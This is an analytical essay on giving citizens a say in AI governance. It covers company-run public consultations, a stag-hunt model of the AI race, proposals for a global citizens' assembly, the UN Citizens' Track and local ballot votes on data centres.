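A company can put a panel's advice into a product without waiting for a parliament to act. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants voted online on one another's proposals and could add their own. Anthropic turned the most widely supported proposals into a list of principles, trained a small model on it, and compared the result with a model trained on the company's own list.

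Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, recounts in her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the model trained on the public's principles was less biased in some areas. She considers this evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. This was one experiment with a small model, but it tested what happens when a developer follows the public's advice, which few other panels have done.

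The effect on Anthropic's products was small. When the company released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had adopted a principle on respect for disability rights from this research. In January 2026 it published a new set of principles for Claude, which Landemore says a small internal team wrote with help from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic had also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them, but the participants did not discuss the questions with one another.

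Meta's panels involved more discussion. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups to consider bullying in the company's virtual reality service. Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people, on how chatbots should behave, including what they should disclose to users, how to respect different cultures and how long to keep data. In 2023 OpenAI instead paid ten teams, chosen from almost 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, writes that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

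All these companies chose the questions and were free to ignore the answers. They had already released chatbots or were about to, and they asked how their products should behave rather than whether to release them. Critics of the Danish conferences complained that organisers framed the subject in advance, and the complaint is stronger when the organiser also sells the product. Still, these panels were at least advising on decisions that the companies could easily correct by changing a chatbot's instructions.

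### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang want citizens to help decide how fast companies develop frontier models. Their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026) starts from an apparent agreement among rivals. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for slower improvement in AI models. Within hours Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." But companies kept racing because each feared that the others would not stop.

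Landemore and Tang distinguish two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue that China will win if they slow down. If the race between countries ended, the companies would lose their best excuse for racing each other.

The essay compares both races to a stag hunt, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that someone else will.

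Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose each company values the possible outcomes as follows:

| The company's choice | All rivals slow down | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If the company thinks the probability that all its rivals will slow down is *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down only if *p* is above 75%. That is hard to reach with many rivals. If there are five, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all five will do so is only 59%. Better information about what rivals are doing could raise the company's confidence above the threshold, and it would then slow down without being forced to.

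The conclusion depends on the 3 in the bottom left of the table, which is what a company gains by racing while everyone else slows down. If it gained 5 instead, it would do better by racing whatever its rivals did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which assurance does not solve, because a company that knew its rivals had slowed down would have a good opportunity to overtake them.

Which game describes AI depends on how much the players value a lead and how much they fear a disaster. The statements of September 2026 are some evidence that it is a stag hunt, and so is the call by more than 1,300 AI company employees for Washington to back an international slowdown. But a chief executive gives up nothing by agreeing that everyone should slow down. Altman later said, in a remark Austin quotes, that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers them. Someone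 with that view may not value a shared slowdown much. A company that is far behind also has more to gain from racing while the leaders wait.

The stag hunt comparison is weaker still for governments. A lead in AI may bring military power, and a government may want that power most when its rival has none. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. That does not sound like a government that would prefer a shared slowdown but doubts its rival would join. The statement could be a bargaining position, and governments have changed their minds about arms races before, but the essay's stag hunt argument holds only if both governments prefer a shared slowdown to winning.

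The parable may also exaggerate how fragile cooperation is. In the parable, the stag escapes if one hunter is absent, but a slowdown among the leading companies could be useful even if a much weaker company kept racing.

### Verification and a trusted witness

Landemore and Tang write that assurance requires verification and a witness all parties find credible. They see the beginning of verification in the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit to their laboratories. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk levels used to judge a model, so the evaluators' reports cannot fully reassure a competitor, much less a rival government. The evaluators also have no access to Chinese laboratories under these agreements, so their reports would tell an American official nothing about whether Chinese companies are slowing down.

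Hunters can see when someone leaves, but a company could use a new model internally for months before anyone outside noticed. If a lead that long were decisive, the others would need to detect cheating almost immediately. This makes verification the most demanding part of the plan.

The essay proposes that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. People chosen by lot have no shares in an AI company and no career in a ministry, and they are hard to influence in advance because nobody knows who they will be. A panel of experts from one country, or from competing companies, could not easily be as impartial.

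Members of a citizens' assembly cannot look at a data centre and tell what a company is training there. They would have to rely on technical inspectors, much as the Danish panels relied on expert witnesses, and a government that distrusted the inspectors would have little reason to trust the assembly's conclusion. An assembly seems better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes a role of this kind, in which an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there is no time to deliberate, and could later review whether they had acted legitimately.

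Independence from governments would be hard to achieve. If a 100-member assembly matched the world's population, about 17 members would be Chinese and four American. The organisers would need the Chinese government's permission to recruit in China, and American officials might doubt that Chinese members could speak freely. Americans might also object to having only four seats on a body that would decide how fast the leading American AI companies could move. Dividing the seats more equally among countries would make the assembly easier for the American government to accept, but less representative of humanity.

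### Would governments listen?

Landemore's August essay gives a fuller, three-stage plan for a global consultation on what AI should be for and what it must never do.

1. The companies use their chatbots to interview hundreds of millions of people, and AI models combine the answers into a draft within months.
2. People from around the world discuss and revise the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators.
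3. Countries hold their own citizens' assemblies, and where possible referendums. A final global assembly, preferably convened by the United Nations, then approves, changes or replaces the text.

Starting with chatbots would make the process fast, but chatbot users do not represent everyone, and Landemore acknowledges that the models may distort what people tell them. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's and did not cover the full range of human moral views. She would let the slower stages correct the first draft. But the companies would still run the first stage, which fits poorly with her and Tang's call a month later for independence from them.

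Landemore does not expect the result to bind governments as a treaty would. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research, computer chips or diplomatic goodwill. These penalties could work on a small country that needs chips, but hardly on the United States or China, whose participation matters most to the plan. The norm could also take decades to gain influence, while the plan's proponents think the AI race is already too fast.

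Landemore points to Ireland and France as proof that national assemblies can work. Ireland's assembly recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, and the government put the question to a binding referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–20 climate convention "without filter", but he rejected some and parliament weakened others. Both national governments had promised their assemblies some kind of response, but no government has promised one to a global assembly on AI.

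In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for using citizens chosen by lot to govern AI. In 2024 Landemore hoped that a permanent global assembly would begin at a United Nations summit that September. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* that organisers were setting one up by March 2025, but that it would deal with climate change first.

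### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

A campaign called the Citizens' Track has the more modest aim of getting international meetings on AI to take account of what citizens' panels have already concluded. It began in March 2026 with an online workshop that the Swiss foreign ministry held with two non-profits, ISWE Foundation and Connected by Data. The organisers drew on a similar arrangement for climate policy, launched at the 2025 climate summit in Brazil, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

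The campaign's white paper appeared on 6 July 2026, the day the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. It mainly proposes "docking points", places in the official process where leaders would hear and consider the results of public deliberations. Davies's summary, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, also asks funders to pay for community assemblies and for the staff who would connect them to international meetings. People who run panels would develop shared materials so that participants everywhere could work from good evidence.

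The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that a companion collection of case studies covers more than 80 exercises from the previous five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. These numbers show that people are willing to take part and that organisers know how to involve them, but they do not measure how often anyone with power changed a decision as a result, which is harder for the campaign to prove.

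The UN included the campaign in the programme, but outside the main meeting. The white paper was launched at an official breakfast side event, and a second event followed on 8 July, after the Dialogue had ended. The Dialogue's co-chairs also spoke at a civil society session connected to the campaign's events, according to the Global Network Initiative. The Dialogue had more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). Only delegates whom the organisers had vetted beforehand could attend (Richardson, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*).

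The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs, in their summary, saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the gaps between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of the four mentions citizens' panels. The closest is a call for "multistakeholder engagement", which at such meetings usually means companies, researchers and campaign groups.

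According to Citizens' Track on AI, the campaign published recommendations at the end of July for the next Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Switzerland will host the next AI summit, also in 2027, which may be a better opportunity than the UN because the Swiss foreign ministry helped to pay for the campaign. But a docking point would guarantee only that citizens are heard, and they might still get no reply.

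### Votes on data centres

American voters had more power on 3 November 2026, when many towns and counties voted on data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI models. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and the industry lost nearly all of them. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes were binding and came before construction, when stopping a project costs least. Like the Cambridge city council in the 1970s, the towns already had power over what happened within their limits, so they could act without a new law on AI or an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Residents could also judge many of a building's likely effects better than those of a new model, since a developer can estimate the building's demand for water and electricity before construction starts.

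The voters had no say over what a company would do with the computers. Some may have opposed AI itself, as the national poll on a pause suggests, but a vote against a data centre does not show whether the voter objected to AI or was worried about the water supply. A company can also build elsewhere, and residents who have refused a data centre may still use a model trained in another state, or lose a job to it. If enough places refuse, building will become slower and more expensive. That could slow the development of frontier models, but it would also affect medical research and ordinary cloud computing.

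A fair objection to leaving such decisions to local voters is that they may refuse a project that would be good for the country as a whole. They bear most of the noise and pressure on local services, while many of the benefits go to people elsewhere. Companies can partly address this by offering the town more, for instance by paying for new power lines or using less water, but a yes-or-no ballot is poorly suited to negotiating such terms.

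Local panels might help with this. DemocracyNext argues for engaging the public on AI locally and regionally rather than through a global assembly, because deliberation at those levels is more likely to lead to action. A town could ask a panel of residents to spend a few weeks questioning a project's developer and the electricity company and proposing conditions, then put the revised project to a vote. The panel would have a clear question and could still influence the decision, and voters could enforce its answer.
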